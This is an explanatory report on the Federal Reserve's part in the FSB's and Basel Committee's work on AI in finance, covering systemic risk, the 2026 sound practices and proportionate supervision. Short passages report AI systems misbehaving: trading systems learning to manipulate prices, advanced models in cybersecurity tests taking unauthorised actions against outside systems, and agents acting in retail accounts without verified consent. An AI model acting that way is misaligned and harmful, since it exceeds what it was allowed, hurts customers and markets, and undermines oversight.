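# The Federal Reserve's role in the Financial Stability Board's and Basel Committee's work on AI in finance

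## How the Federal Reserve takes part in the two bodies

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision are international bodies in which national authorities agree on how to oversee finance. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank and one of the country's main bank supervisors, belongs to both. Both have worked on artificial intelligence (AI), which banks, insurers and trading firms increasingly use to judge borrowers, catch fraud and manage investments. The FSB's main texts on AI are two reports, published in November 2017 and November 2024, and a list of 12 "sound practices" for adopting AI, released for comment in June 2026 and published in final form that October. A Fed official chaired the group that drafted the 2017 report, and another chairs the committee responsible for the 2026 practices. The Fed's part in the 2024 report is much less clear.

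### Mandates, members and legal weight

The G20, a forum of large economies, set up the FSB in 2009 after the global financial crisis. The FSB brings together national authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, international institutions such as the International Monetary Fund, and the groups where banking, insurance and securities regulators meet (FSB, 2026). It reaches about 70 other jurisdictions through six regional groups. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, chairs it, and its secretariat is in Basel, Switzerland.

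Three Americans are on the FSB's list of members: Michelle Bowman, the Fed's Vice Chair for Supervision; Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of securities markets; and Erin Browne, an under secretary at the Treasury. The FSB's *Organisation Chart* (2025) also lists Lisa Cook, another Fed governor, as a co-chair of the regional group for the Americas.

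The Basel Committee is older than the FSB and deals only with banks. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries created it in 1974. Two of its four US members are part of the Federal Reserve, namely the Federal Reserve Board in Washington and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The other two are the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks. Neither the OCC nor the FDIC is a member of the FSB.

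Neither body can make law. FSB decisions are not binding and create no legal rights or duties, according to a notice at the front of each of its AI reports. Basel standards carry more weight because members commit to implementing them, but they too have no legal force until a national authority writes them into its own rules. The Basel III capital standards, for example, became binding on American banks only after the Fed, the OCC and the FDIC adopted their own versions in 2013.

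### Five terms

Supervision is an authority's ongoing examination of individual banks, as distinct from writing rules. Examiners read a bank's files, question its managers and tell it what to fix.

Model risk is the risk of loss or bad decisions because a model is wrong or because people use it wrongly. For example, software that a bank uses to decide who gets a loan may underestimate the chance of default in a bad year if it was trained on data from good years. Explainability is the degree to which people can understand why a model gave a particular output. Poor explainability is a problem for a loan officer who cannot find out why the software turned an applicant down, and for an examiner who asks about the decision later.

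Systemic risk is the risk that trouble spreads until the financial system can no longer serve the economy. A bad lending model at one bank is usually a problem only for that bank, but it might be a systemic risk if hundreds of banks use it.

Generative AI produces new text, images or other content in response to a user's request. Chatbots are the most familiar example. Public interest in generative AI grew rapidly when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, five years after the FSB's first AI report.

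### How a non-binding text reaches a bank examiner

US examiners apply US law, regulations and agency guidance. They could not cite a bank for departing from an FSB practice, because the practices are not legally binding. The FSB's consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), offered a "menu" from which firms could choose, said the FSB did not seek to set an international standard, and reminded firms that adopting the practices would not release them from local law.

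Still, such a text can matter in an examination in at least three ways. The most formal is for a US agency to adopt an idea from it in American guidance or rules, which examiners can then apply.

The Fed also takes part less formally, through individual officials. Congress created the post of Vice Chair for Supervision after the financial crisis to oversee the Fed's supervision of banks. Bowman holds that post and also chairs the FSB committee responsible for the sound practices, so she knows the FSB's thinking directly. In a July 2026 speech, *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*, Bowman (2026) said that the Fed had been monitoring banks' use of AI for nearly a decade and that American work had helped to inform the FSB's draft. An examiner may therefore meet an international practice that was partly American to begin with, which makes it hard to tell how much difference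 the FSB text itself made.

Banks can also bring the FSB's practices into supervision themselves. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden told clients that the practices were likely to influence supervisors, and advised them to compare their own controls with the FSB's and keep a central inventory of their AI uses. A bank that follows this advice will have records based on the FSB's practices to show its examiners. Skadden's forecast is weak evidence about what examiners will do, because the firm advises banks on compliance, but its advice is a quite plausible description of how large international banks prepare for many supervisors at once.

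### The 2017 report

The best evidence that the Fed helped write any of these texts is Annex C of the FSB's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in financial services* (2017), which lists its drafters. They belonged to the Financial Innovation Network, a group of officials within the FSB chaired by John Schindler, then an associate director for financial stability at the Federal Reserve Board. Two other members, Beth Caviness and Jonathan Landesman, came from the New York Fed, where Caviness was an officer in the markets group and Landesman was a data scientist.

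Two advisers, Elizabeth Jacobs and Ayeh Bandeh-Ahmadi, came from the Treasury's Office of Financial Research. Irina Leonova, a policy analyst, came from the FDIC, so the staff who write an FSB report need not come from agencies with seats on the FSB's top bodies.

Counting the chairman, six of the 23 people on the main list worked for US agencies, three of them for the Fed. No other country had more than three. The list probably understates how many people contributed, since the FSB said that colleagues at the same institutions had often helped.

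The list of names doesn't show who wrote which chapter. As chairman, Schindler presumably had much say over the outline and final wording, but this is a guess based on how such groups tend to work. The team also included officials from Brazil, Hong Kong, Italy, Japan, Mexico, the Netherlands, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the European Union's securities regulator, and its report is not a statement of Fed policy.

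The network held two workshops while it was drafting, one in San Francisco on 4 April 2017 and one in Basel on 27 June. Participants included people from seven financial institutions, six AI firms, three large technology companies and two industry organisations, from North America, Europe and Asia. Team members and the FSB's secretariat also spoke privately with companies in various countries.

The FSB's report credited industry representatives with the point that firms struggle to audit AI models when they lack skilled staff. Some supervisors thought they needed to examine how a firm specifies a model during development and governs it after launch, a view the report traced to the workshops and to discussions among the drafters. The companies building and using AI therefore had some influence on how supervisors first described its problems, which is unsurprising given that the drafters complained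 of having almost no data on adoption.

The FSB (2022) later appointed Schindler Secretary General, in November 2022, when he was a senior associate director in the Fed Board's Division of Financial Stability. He still held the post in July 2026, when GFMA (2026), a trade association for large financial firms, copied him on its comments about the draft sound practices. His career is a personal link between the two institutions, but as Secretary General he works for the FSB and not for the Fed.

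### The 2024 report

The FSB's *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has no counterpart to Annex C in its table of contents, which lists an annex on the supply chain for large language models, a glossary and a list of abbreviations after the conclusion. In the introduction, the FSB describes its method but names no drafter or committee. It says it assessed member jurisdictions' experience, reviewed existing research and met with outsiders, including at a joint roundtable with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

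The FSB's Standing Committee on Assessment of Vulnerabilities may have overseen the 2024 report, because it monitors weak points in the global financial system and proposes action on them, which is close to what the report does for AI. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, now chairs the committee, but he took over in March 2025, according to the FSB (2025), after the report came out. Even if the committee did oversee the work, we would still not know what Fed staff contributed.

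The remaining evidence is that the Fed was a member of the FSB in November 2024 and that a former Fed official, Schindler, was the FSB's Secretary General. These facts don't show whether the Fed was heavily involved in the drafting or hardly involved at all.

Randal Quarles's career shows why a Fed official's title at the FSB is not enough to establish the Fed's part in its AI work. Quarles was the Fed's Vice Chair for Supervision from 2017 to 2021 and began a three-year term as chair of the FSB, its highest position, on 2 December 2018, according to the Milken Institute's biographical page *Randal Quarles*. The FSB's first AI report appeared 13 months before he became chair, and the second almost three years after his term was due to end.

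### The 2026 sound practices

There is also good evidence of who did what on the sound practices. Bowman, a Fed governor since 2018 and a former community banker and Kansas bank commissioner, became Vice Chair for Supervision in June 2025. On 29 July she began a renewable two-year term as chair of the FSB's Standing Committee on Supervisory and Regulatory Cooperation, as Central Banking's *People* column reported. The committee handles financial stability questions that arise in making supervisory and regulatory policy. The FSB's *Members of Standing Committee on Supervisory and Regulatory Cooperation* shows that the Fed, the SEC and the Treasury held the American seats shortly before her appointment, when the chair was vacant.

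The chair can put items on the agenda, and by her own account Bowman started the work on AI when she set out her priorities for the committee in late 2025. This is stronger involvement than membership alone, because without her decision the FSB might have produced a different text on AI in 2026, or none.

Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, led the workstream and ran the drafting, rather than Bowman. Bowman thanked Ho for finishing in "a very compressed timeframe". The FSB published the draft on 10 June 2026, little more than half a year after the work began. Bowman also thanked the staff of the FSB's secretariat, and colleagues at the Treasury and the SEC who had "collaborated with us to produce this report".

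Fed staff also had a continuing role. At the FSB's online event on 7 July, Bowman said that Fed and secretariat staff were eager to consider comments and work them into the final version. The comment period closed on 22 July. GFMA addressed its letter to Bowman as the committee's chair and to Ho as the workstream's lead.

Bowman may have reinforced the draft's emphasis on materiality (how much a given use of AI matters to a firm's business or legal duties) and proportionality (fitting controls to a firm's size and the risk of the use), though she did not necessarily introduce it. She stressed both in her speech, and a footnote in the draft on the uses of AI cites a 2024 work of hers. But the FSB also described a proportionate, risk-based approach as one that it and other international bodies already favoured. In the speech, Bowman gave the usual disclaimer that her views were not necessarily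 those of her colleagues on the Board.

The United States could also influence the FSB's work through the G20, whose presidency it held in 2026. The country holding the presidency can ask the FSB for particular pieces of work. A release reproduced on 12 October in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) describes the AI practices as one of several reports that the FSB was delivering at the American presidency's request. Another was a consultation on modernising regulation and supervision. The US government had therefore requested a report that a committee under an American chair produced with help from three American agencies.

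The FSB published the final version on 15 October, the day G20 finance ministers and central bank governors were due to meet. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), the FSB added material after the consultation on agentic AI (systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human direction), documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. The practices remained voluntary.

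### The Fed and the Basel Committee

The Federal Reserve Board and the New York Fed are both members of the Basel Committee, which gives each a formal say in what the committee adopts. Membership does not mean that they wrote the committee's work on AI. The SEC, for example, has a seat at the FSB, but the list of drafters for the FSB's 2017 report includes nobody from the SEC. Crediting the Fed with a Basel text would require knowing who led the working group or drafted the text.

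Erik Thedéen, the governor of Sweden's central bank, chairs the Basel Committee. The FSB's *Members of the Steering Committee* lists both him and Bowman. The Basel Committee's chair also had a seat on the supervisory committee that Bowman went on to lead. Officials from the two bodies can therefore discuss their work on AI in a committee chaired by a Fed official. In 2026, the FSB's drafters used Basel Committee publications among their sources.

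## The case that AI could put the whole financial system at risk

The main argument for treating AI as a systemic risk is that ten banks that buy the same model from the same supplier can all make the same mistake on the same day. This can happen even if each bank has behaved sensibly by choosing a good model and a reliable supplier, then testing and monitoring the model. Examiners who look at banks one at a time could approve every one of them and still miss the danger, because it comes from the banks' use of the same model.

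### What the FSB foresaw in 2017

The FSB called its 2017 report a "horizon-scanning piece" and thought AI showed substantial promise if firms managed its risks properly. But it also identified several ways problems might spread through the financial system.

One risk was dependence on a few suppliers. The market for AI services tends to favour large providers, because a service often improves as more people use it and adding a customer costs little. A supplier could therefore become as important to the financial system as a big bank without any financial regulator overseeing it.

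The FSB also expected firms that use the same data to become linked in unforeseen ways. It gave the example of an investor who estimates a shop's sales by having software count the cars in satellite images of its car park. If a lender and an insurer both bought those images, an error in them would hurt both firms, even though neither had lent the other money and their accounts would not reveal the connection.

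The FSB worried about opaque models for a similar reason. One bank that can't explain its model has an audit problem, but if most banks can't explain theirs, supervisors will struggle to predict how the financial system would react to a shock, or to work out afterwards what went wrong.

Models trained only on data from calm markets, such as lending software trained only on data from good years, can fail when conditions worsen. This is ordinary model risk when it happens at one bank. It is much worse if every bank's model was trained on data from the same calm decade, because the models would probably all fail at about the same time.

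According to the FSB, if many firms rely on the same data and algorithms, a shock to that data could affect them "as if it were a single node" in the network, even if they are legally separate. Markets need firms to differ, because somebody has to buy when others want to sell. Having many firms therefore provides much less protection if they all react alike.

### Third-party concentration

By November 2024 the FSB had sorted its concerns into four main vulnerabilities. The most concrete is third-party concentration, which means that many financial firms depend on the same few outside suppliers. Firms need specialised chips, cloud computing and pre-trained models (which a developer trains and customers then use or adapt), and the FSB found that all three markets were highly concentrated. Two banks might buy chatbots from different software companies that both depend on the same model developer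 or cloud provider.

A made-up example shows why this matters even if the shared supplier is as reliable as the others. In one case, ten banks each use a different AI supplier, and each supplier has an independent 1% chance of failing each day. In the other, all ten banks use one supplier with the same 1% daily chance of failing.

| On any given day | Ten separate suppliers | One shared supplier |
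|---|---|---|
| Expected number of banks hit | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one bank is hit | about 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten are hit | 0.01 to the tenth power, almost nil | 1% |

The average damage is the same, but a shared supplier concentrates it on fewer days. Over 250 working days, separate suppliers would cause trouble on about 24 days, almost always at just one bank, whose customers and trading partners could turn to the other nine. A shared supplier would cause trouble on only two or three days, but on those days nobody could turn to another bank. A supervisor who looked only at each bank's own record of outages would see no difference between the two arrangements.

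The example leaves out some points in favour of sharing a supplier. One large supplier may well be more reliable than ten small ones, and if it failed on only 0.1% of days, the expected number of banks hit would fall by 90%. But all ten would still go down together about once every thousand days. Backups help more. If all ten banks had a second supplier, and each supplier failed independently on 1% of days, the chance of losing both on the same day would be 0.01%. A backup helps little, however, if it runs on the same cloud as the main supplier.

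Real outages have followed this pattern on a smaller scale. The Financial Stability Board's *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world*, a speech on crisis planning, described the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted services across countries in July 2024. A later Google Cloud failure in London interrupted card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals at Revolut, a financial app, along with services at several other institutions. Both were failures of ordinary software or cloud services, not AI models, and neither caused a financial crisis. They are good evidence that a shared supplier's failure can disrupt several firms at once, but much weaker evidence that such an outage could threaten the financial system.

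### Market correlation

Market correlation here means that firms trade, lend or price alike because they use similar models or data. The FSB feared that this could worsen market stress and make buyers harder to find. Suppose prices fall and a widely used model recommends selling in response. Its users sell, prices fall further, and the model recommends selling again. Automation could make this worse by leaving no time for a person to consider whether the price had become a bargain. In lending, firms using similar models might all downgrade the same industry at once and cut off its credit.

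A reasonable objection to this is that traders have a strong reason to differ from one another, because a trading signal that all their competitors have is worth very little. There is some support for this in the FSB's 2017 report, which describes hedge funds and other firms using AI to find uncorrelated returns, meaning profits that don't rise and fall with everyone else's. The reason to differ is weaker in lending and risk management, where a bank rarely gets into trouble for using the same well-regarded model as its peers. Correlation may therefore be more of a problem in those areas than in trading.

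### Cyber attacks and model risk

AI can increase cyber risk by helping criminals attack more often and do more damage. It also gives them more to attack, because firms that adopt AI use more data, rely on more specialised suppliers and give outsiders new ways to interact with their systems.

The last of the four vulnerabilities combines model risk, data quality and governance. Some AI methods are hard to explain, and developers often don't disclose their training data, so a bank may be unable to judge whether the data suited its purpose. Generative models also hallucinate, presenting false statements as fact. The FSB tied this danger to firms that lack robust AI governance. Of the four vulnerabilities, this is the one a single bank can do most to address.

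Training models on synthetic data could also add to systemic risk. Developers who run short of real data can use data generated by other models. According to the FSB, continued reliance on such data reduces the information from the tails of the distribution, which represent rare and extreme events. A model could therefore be trained on plenty of data that contains little information about crashes, as can happen with data from calm markets.

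In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Kansas City Fed's annual symposium at Jackson Hole, the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) took the worry about explainability further than the FSB did. He described a future of "asymmetric understanding," in which AI agents learn how people think and respond, but people can't reliably predict what the agents will do. Prices would become harder to interpret, and central banks would be at a disadvantage in dealing with markets. Brunnermeier proposed keeping some markets separate so that people could fall back on them, and giving central banks simpler and more robust rules. His argument is conceptual. It gives a reason to prepare for such a future but doesn't show that it has arrived.

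### Fraud, disinformation and misaligned AI

The FSB also warned, outside its four main categories, that generative AI could increase financial fraud and help people spread disinformation in markets. A fake report that a sound bank is failing can bring the bank down if enough depositors believe it and withdraw their money.

The FSB also mentioned misaligned AI, meaning systems not calibrated to stay within legal, regulatory and ethical limits. For example, a trading system whose only goal is profit might learn to manipulate prices. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) described research by Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein on how well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to exploit "positive-feedback" investors, who buy because prices are rising and sell because they are falling. Speculators could profit by starting a price movement,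 letting these investors extend it and then trading against them. If several AI systems learned to do this, they could cause harm that no person planned, which would be difficult to prosecute under laws that depend on intent.

The FSB also thought that AI might, in the longer term, change the structure of markets, the wider economy and energy use in ways that affect financial firms.

The FSB's three recommendations were mild by comparison. It suggested that national authorities and international standard-setting bodies consider filling gaps in data on AI use, assessing whether current rules and supervision adequately address the vulnerabilities, and improving their own ability to oversee AI, for instance by sharing information across borders and sectors. It did not propose new capital requirements or a ban on any use of AI. It said that existing frameworks already addressed many of the vulnerabilities,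 which is also a large part of the case for relying on banks' ordinary risk management.

### What changed between 2017 and 2024

The basic worries changed surprisingly little between the two reports, even though ChatGPT came out in between. The 2017 report already covered dependence on suppliers, hidden links and opaque models. The biggest difference is that it described supplier dependence as something that might arise "in the future", while the later report describes it as already present in the market. Cybersecurity also became one of the four main vulnerabilities, after being listed in 2017 among ordinary management issues.

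The FSB attributed most of the change in adoption to supply factors, including better models, cheaper computing, cloud services and pre-trained models. The spread of pre-trained models probably matters most for systemic risk, because banks that rent the same general-purpose model share many of the same mistakes. A model that a bank trains on its own customers' records tends to make mistakes peculiar to that bank. Language models also let employees give instructions in ordinary language, which means many more of them could use AI. The FSB cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that the financial sector's annual investment in AI could rise from $166 billion in 2023 to $400 billion by 2027.

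The FSB said in 2017 that data on AI usage were largely unavailable, and its 2024 report still lacked comprehensive figures. Money and Banking's *On AI and Financial Stability* (2024), a commentary published the day after that report, opened with the FSB's admission that authorities had an "even more limited view" of AI at firms with little or no financial regulation. This lack of data is a serious problem for the argument about market correlation, because such firms do a good deal of trading.

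The limited evidence the FSB had in 2024 was fairly reassuring. Firms mostly used AI for internal operations and compliance, and many were cautious about generative AI. A bank won't cause a market crash by using a language model to summarise documents. But the FSB also thought the technology's accessibility could speed up adoption, and its evidence is now two years old, so it may be out of date.

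In October 2025, the FSB followed up its own recommendation on data with a report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, which Bailey (2025) introduced in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*. The FSB found that authorities were generally at an early stage of monitoring AI, held back by gaps in data and a lack of common definitions. If one country counts a spreadsheet's forecasting tool as AI and another counts only chatbots, we learn very little from adding up their figures. So eight years after the first report, nobody could say with much confidence how many of the world's banks depended on the same few models for important decisions. The missing data leaves the systemic case in doubt, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

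### Whether language models herd

Two Federal Reserve economists, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, tested one part of the case in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI: Taming the Animal Spirits* (2025). They had language models take the place of people in classic laboratory experiments on herding, the habit of following other traders instead of one's own information. In these experiments, a trader receives a private hint about an asset's value, sees how earlier traders acted, and then decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing.

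The models relied mostly on their private hints and made more rational decisions than people had. Hansen and Lee concluded that AI trading advice might lead to fewer bubbles caused by following the crowd. But the models could be led to herd when they were explicitly instructed to maximise profit and herding was the profitable choice. Other variations showed that the models had picked up some human biases.

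This is evidence against the claim that AI traders will panic together, but it does not settle whether AI would make firms' trades more correlated. The models in the experiment had separate hints, so one trader's information could offset another's. The FSB's concern was that firms would have the same information and process it in the same way. Traders who ignore the crowd will still sell together if they use the same model on the same data. The experiment was also a simplified game with no real money, and it used models from 2025, which are well behind those of late 2026.

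### Barr's speech of November 2026

Michael Barr, a Fed governor and Bowman's predecessor as Vice Chair for Supervision, argued at length in Milan on 16 November 2026 that AI could put the whole financial system at risk. He said the speech, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026), was his fourth exclusively about AI in a year.

Much of what Barr said about trading follows the FSB's reasoning. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he said that traders who use a small group of models with overlapping training data could respond to news in similar ways, and that a shared flaw or manipulated inputs could then disrupt markets more broadly. He also said that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading.

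His warning about bank runs went beyond what the FSB had emphasised in 2024. Banks lend out most of their deposits and can't get all the money back at short notice. They survive partly because most depositors are slow to move their money. An AI agent with control of a customer's account might notice a better interest rate or a sign of trouble at the bank and transfer the money at once. If many customers had such agents, a run could be over before the bank or its regulators could respond. This could happen without anyone making a mistake, since each agent would be serving its own customer well.

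Barr said major banks had already reported AI agents trying to act in retail accounts without verifiable authorisation, or without confirmation that the actions matched customers' requests. The Hong Kong outlet 信報財經新聞 reported in *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026) that he called for explicit, verified consent to specific actions, technical limits on what agents can do, and constraints based on both rules and values.

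Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, found that experts doubt AI agents will sweep consumers' deposits out of their banks any time soon, because of technical hurdles and depositors' inertia. That seems right for now, but inertia may not be a lasting defence, because agents would remove it if people came to trust them with their accounts.

Barr was also concerned about the money going into AI companies. EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026) reported him saying that these companies' off-balance-sheet obligations had passed $3 trillion and were growing faster than their recorded debt. Complex financing could make it hard for investors to know who would bear the losses if AI investments lost value. This risk to the financial system is very different from the risk of a bank using a bad model, because it would exist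 even if no bank used AI.

Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that 87% of the contacts surveyed for the Fed's latest Financial Stability Report cited AI as a salient risk, a figure published just before the speech. Their worries included cyberattacks, complex AI-related financing and a fall in share prices if AI earnings slowed. The distinction matters here because two of these three worries are about AI as an investment. The figure shows that concern is widespread among the people the Fed consults, but it doesn't measure how likely any of the FSB's mechanisms are.

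### The FSB Chair's letters of 2026

The cyber part of the case has become more urgent since 2024. In *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, published on 31 August, Bailey (2026) warned of a possible disorderly market correction and of the risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. In its press release on the letter, the FSB called these models' potential effect on cyber risk the most immediate concern. It also warned that equity investors' borrowing was interacting with high valuations and optimism about AI in a way that could amplify a fall in share prices.

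The letter followed cybersecurity tests by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute in which advanced models had taken unauthorised actions against outside systems (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). Bailey asked financial firms and technology providers to prepare for simultaneous disruption at several firms or at suppliers they share, as with the ten banks that use one supplier. He wanted firms to be able to restore critical systems and data from "bare metal", meaning on empty machines.

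Martin illustrated how bad such an attack might be with a worst-case scenario from the British government's latest National Risk Register, in which attackers overwrite the data of financial infrastructure and recovery could take years. People who no longer trust their account balances might withdraw their money in large numbers, turning a technical failure into a run. Widespread exploitation of newly disclosed software flaws had not yet appeared when Martin wrote at the start of September.

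Bailey also said that many countries lacked safeguards for developing and releasing advanced models, and called for coordinated action to close the gaps. This goes well beyond bank supervision, because banks have no say in whether a developer releases a model that is good at breaking into them, and their supervisors usually have none either. The FSB was also looking at how financial firms could safely use frontier models to defend themselves.

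Bailey's second letter on AI risks (2026), dated 12 October, went to the same ministers and governors before their meeting that month. The FSB's announcement, reproduced by Basar, listed AI among the risks to the global financial system, alongside volatile government bond markets and weaknesses in private credit (lending by investment funds and other non-banks). The letter also introduced the finished sound practices for individual firms. The FSB said safe adoption of AI would remain an important part of its agenda in 2027.

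## The case for lighter supervision of low-risk AI uses

Much of the AI that banks use could hardly endanger a bank, let alone the financial system. Michelle Bowman thinks examiners should worry much less about low-risk tools, such as one that summarises documents, than about software used to decide who gets a loan. She also worries that banks and their customers will lose out if supervision discourages useful technology.

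### Bowman's argument

Bowman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in the financial system*, said that supervisors need to understand exactly what a bank is using AI for. She wanted to know whether the AI would do material tasks, how widely employees could use it, and whether it directly affected customers, as it does in credit decisions. She gave the remarks on 27 April to a roundtable of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators, and they were published on 1 May.

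This fits a wider change at the Fed, which had spent the previous year shifting its supervision towards material financial risk. Bowman said it was giving priority to the problems that lead banks to fail. An examiner who spends a week on the paperwork for a harmless tool has a week less to examine the bank's bad loans. In her July speech, Bowman used a broader test for AI, under which it can also be material because of a firm's legal and regulatory obligations. This test would cover unfair lending, which a test of financial risk alone could miss, because a lending model could reject applicants unfairly for years without threatening the bank.

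Bowman also wants banks to build on their existing risk management. She said the Fed's guidance on outside suppliers had been vague for too long and that the Fed was simplifying it. American agencies had just removed generative and agentic AI from their model-risk guidance, and she expected banks to manage those systems through other risk and governance practices.

She is particularly concerned about small banks, which may lack the resources of larger banks but whose customers still want the latest technology. If a bank with 50 employees had to produce the same files as a bank with 200,000, it might reasonably decide not to use AI at all.

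The harm from discouraging AI adoption is easiest to see in fraud, because a bank that avoids AI will still face criminals who use it. The FSB said in its June draft that not adopting AI may limit a firm's ability to manage fraud. Better Markets' *Response to Consultation* called this an important observation, even though Better Markets is an American group that usually campaigns for stricter financial regulation.

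The draft also describes a large regional bank that used machine learning to spot smaller businesses whose cash flow was getting worse. In 2022 the model identified over 95% of the loans that went bad, at least three months before the borrowers had trouble repaying. Over 80% of the at-risk borrowers it identified avoided default. These figures are impressive, but they omit how many healthy businesses the model wrongly flagged and how many of the struggling ones would have recovered anyway.

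Bowman shares some of the worries about systemic risk. She spent part of her April speech on Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws, an ability that can help banks repair their systems or criminals break into them. The Treasury Secretary and the Fed's chair had called the largest banks together that month to discuss the model. In July, Bowman asked for comments on where the FSB's draft was too prescriptive and where it had missed material risks.

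### The 12 sound practices

The FSB's draft presents similar ideas as advice to firms. Practices 1 to 4 cover firm-wide governance, 5 to 10 cover the life of an individual AI system, and 11 and 12 cover cyber risk and suppliers.

| Practice | What it asks of a firm |
|---|---|
| 1. Strategic direction and oversight | The board and senior managers fit AI to the firm's strategy and appetite for risk, and may prohibit some uses |
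| 2. Governance and accountability | Decide who is responsible for what, and keep testers independent of developers |
| 3. Risk management framework | Add AI to existing risk procedures and record where the firm uses it |
| 4. Organisational adaptability | Train staff, learn from incidents and update controls as AI changes |
| 5. Materiality and risk assessment | Judge how much each use matters and what harm it could do, at the start and again later |
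| 6. Selection | Pick a model that suits the job, which may be a simpler and cheaper one |
| 7. Data governance | Make sure data are accurate, complete and secure, and record where they came from |
| 8. Explainability and transparency | Prefer explainable AI where feasible or add other controls, and give people the information they need |
| 9. Performance management | Test the system before launch and keep monitoring it |
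| 10. Human oversight | Give people the ability, authority and incentive to intervene |
| 11. Cyber and ICT risk | Protect AI systems, rehearse attacks, share information and use AI for defence where it helps |
| 12. Third-party risk | Vet suppliers, secure rights to information and plan for losing a supplier |

All 12 are voluntary, and smaller firms, or firms with simple or low-risk uses, may apply only the relevant ones or modify them.

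The draft illustrates the practices with case studies from real but unnamed firms. One large international bank was already monitoring more than 80 million signals a day from payments and digital banking. Its own staff spent three months building an AI agent to look for new kinds of fraud. The agent assesses how serious a suspicious pattern is and drafts a rule to detect it, and the bank's fraud analysts must approve every new rule before it takes effect.

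This division of labour seems sensible because the bank processes millions of payments a day, far too many for people to check, but its analysts can read a list of proposed rules. The agent has helped write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. According to the draft, it also helped cut fraud losses by over 20% in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year, compared with a year earlier. We can't tell how much of that fall came from the agent, since fraud losses change for other reasons too. Analysts who have approved hundreds of good rules may also stop reading them closely. Practice 10 addresses this by suggesting that firms investigate when reviewers approve everything an agent recommends.

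Most of the case studies describe successes. In one exception, a large bank built a machine-learning model for its trading business and found in testing that it didn't consistently beat the existing model. The training data was also unrepresentative of the data the model would process in use. In line with practice 9, the bank postponed the new model and kept the old one.

### A document summariser and a credit model

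The FSB treats the materiality of an AI use as separate from its risk, meaning the harm it could do to the firm or its customers. An AI agent that does a trivial office task has low materiality but may be high-risk if it can open files containing customer data. So a bank can't justify light controls just by showing that a task is unimportant.

In one example from the draft's annexes, a firm uses a language model to find and summarise documents, including prospectuses. There is no single correct summary to compare the results with, so employees check them against the originals and look for invented facts. They also run the same query hours or days apart to see whether the answers stay similar. A person must review all output for accuracy before it circulates within the firm.

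In the second example, a retail lender wants to replace a conventional model with a machine-learning model that performs somewhat better. The new model uses hundreds of features of each applicant, and the lender doesn't fully understand how it combines them. Before launch, experts in consumer law review the data and results. They find features that look harmless but are correlated with characteristics the lender may not lawfully use, and the lender drops those features. It then holds the new model to a higher performance standard than it otherwise would, monitors it closely and runs the old one alongside for comparison.

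Using AI to summarize documents and using it to decide on loans differ mainly in who suffers from a mistake. An employee who doubts a summary can open the original document, but a rejected loan applicant can't inspect the model and may never learn that it was wrong. The lender therefore needs legal review, tests for bias and a way for applicants to appeal. These controls are expensive and are much easier to justify for loans than for summaries.

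Still, the summariser's controls are not very light. Suppose a bank produces 2,000 summaries a day and a careful check takes five minutes. Checking them all would take about 167 hours, or a full working day for 21 people, while checking one in twenty would take one person about a day. Full review may be worth it for prospectuses, where an error could affect an investment, but it would be excessive for notes of routine meetings.

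Proportionality also depends on the firm. The draft describes some large banks that keep their inventories of AI uses in dedicated software, and some banks with few AI uses that keep theirs in spreadsheets. A spreadsheet seems adequate for listing five tools. But a wrongful rejection is just as serious for the applicant when the bank is small, so small size is a better reason for simpler records than for weaker tests of a credit model.

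Bowman went somewhat further than the draft when she said it had emphasised a lighter "supervisory and regulatory touch" for lower-risk uses. The draft is mostly about how firms should match their own controls to the risk. Examiners could easily apply the same reasoning and ask less of firms when the risk is low, but supervisors would have to make that decision themselves.

### Objections that the draft is too prescriptive

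The FSB lists more than 120 responses to the consultation, from banks, insurers, technology companies, individuals and trade groups including the American Bankers Association.

GFMA supported the practices in general but thought supervisors might treat parts of them as requirements. It wanted the FSB to make clear that dedicated inventory software, detailed documentation and named cybersecurity frameworks are examples. It also objected to language that might require human oversight of every use. It said automated alerts and independent tests may work better for low-risk tools than manual reviews that add nothing.

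GFMA's worry has some basis, even though the draft calls itself a menu and says that oversight should depend on risk. The practices are written in the present tense, as things "financial institutions" do, and an examiner could easily take them to be what every responsible bank does. The draft also says boards are "strongly encouraged" to refer to them.

GFMA's members would pay for extra controls, so they have an interest in keeping them light. That interest matters most for GFMA's suggestion that business units could test and monitor lower-risk uses without the "second line", the staff who check risks independently. A unit that wants a tool has a reason to call it low-risk. Independent staff could leave the routine testing to the business unit but still check whether the use is low-risk, which would take them much less time than doing the testing.

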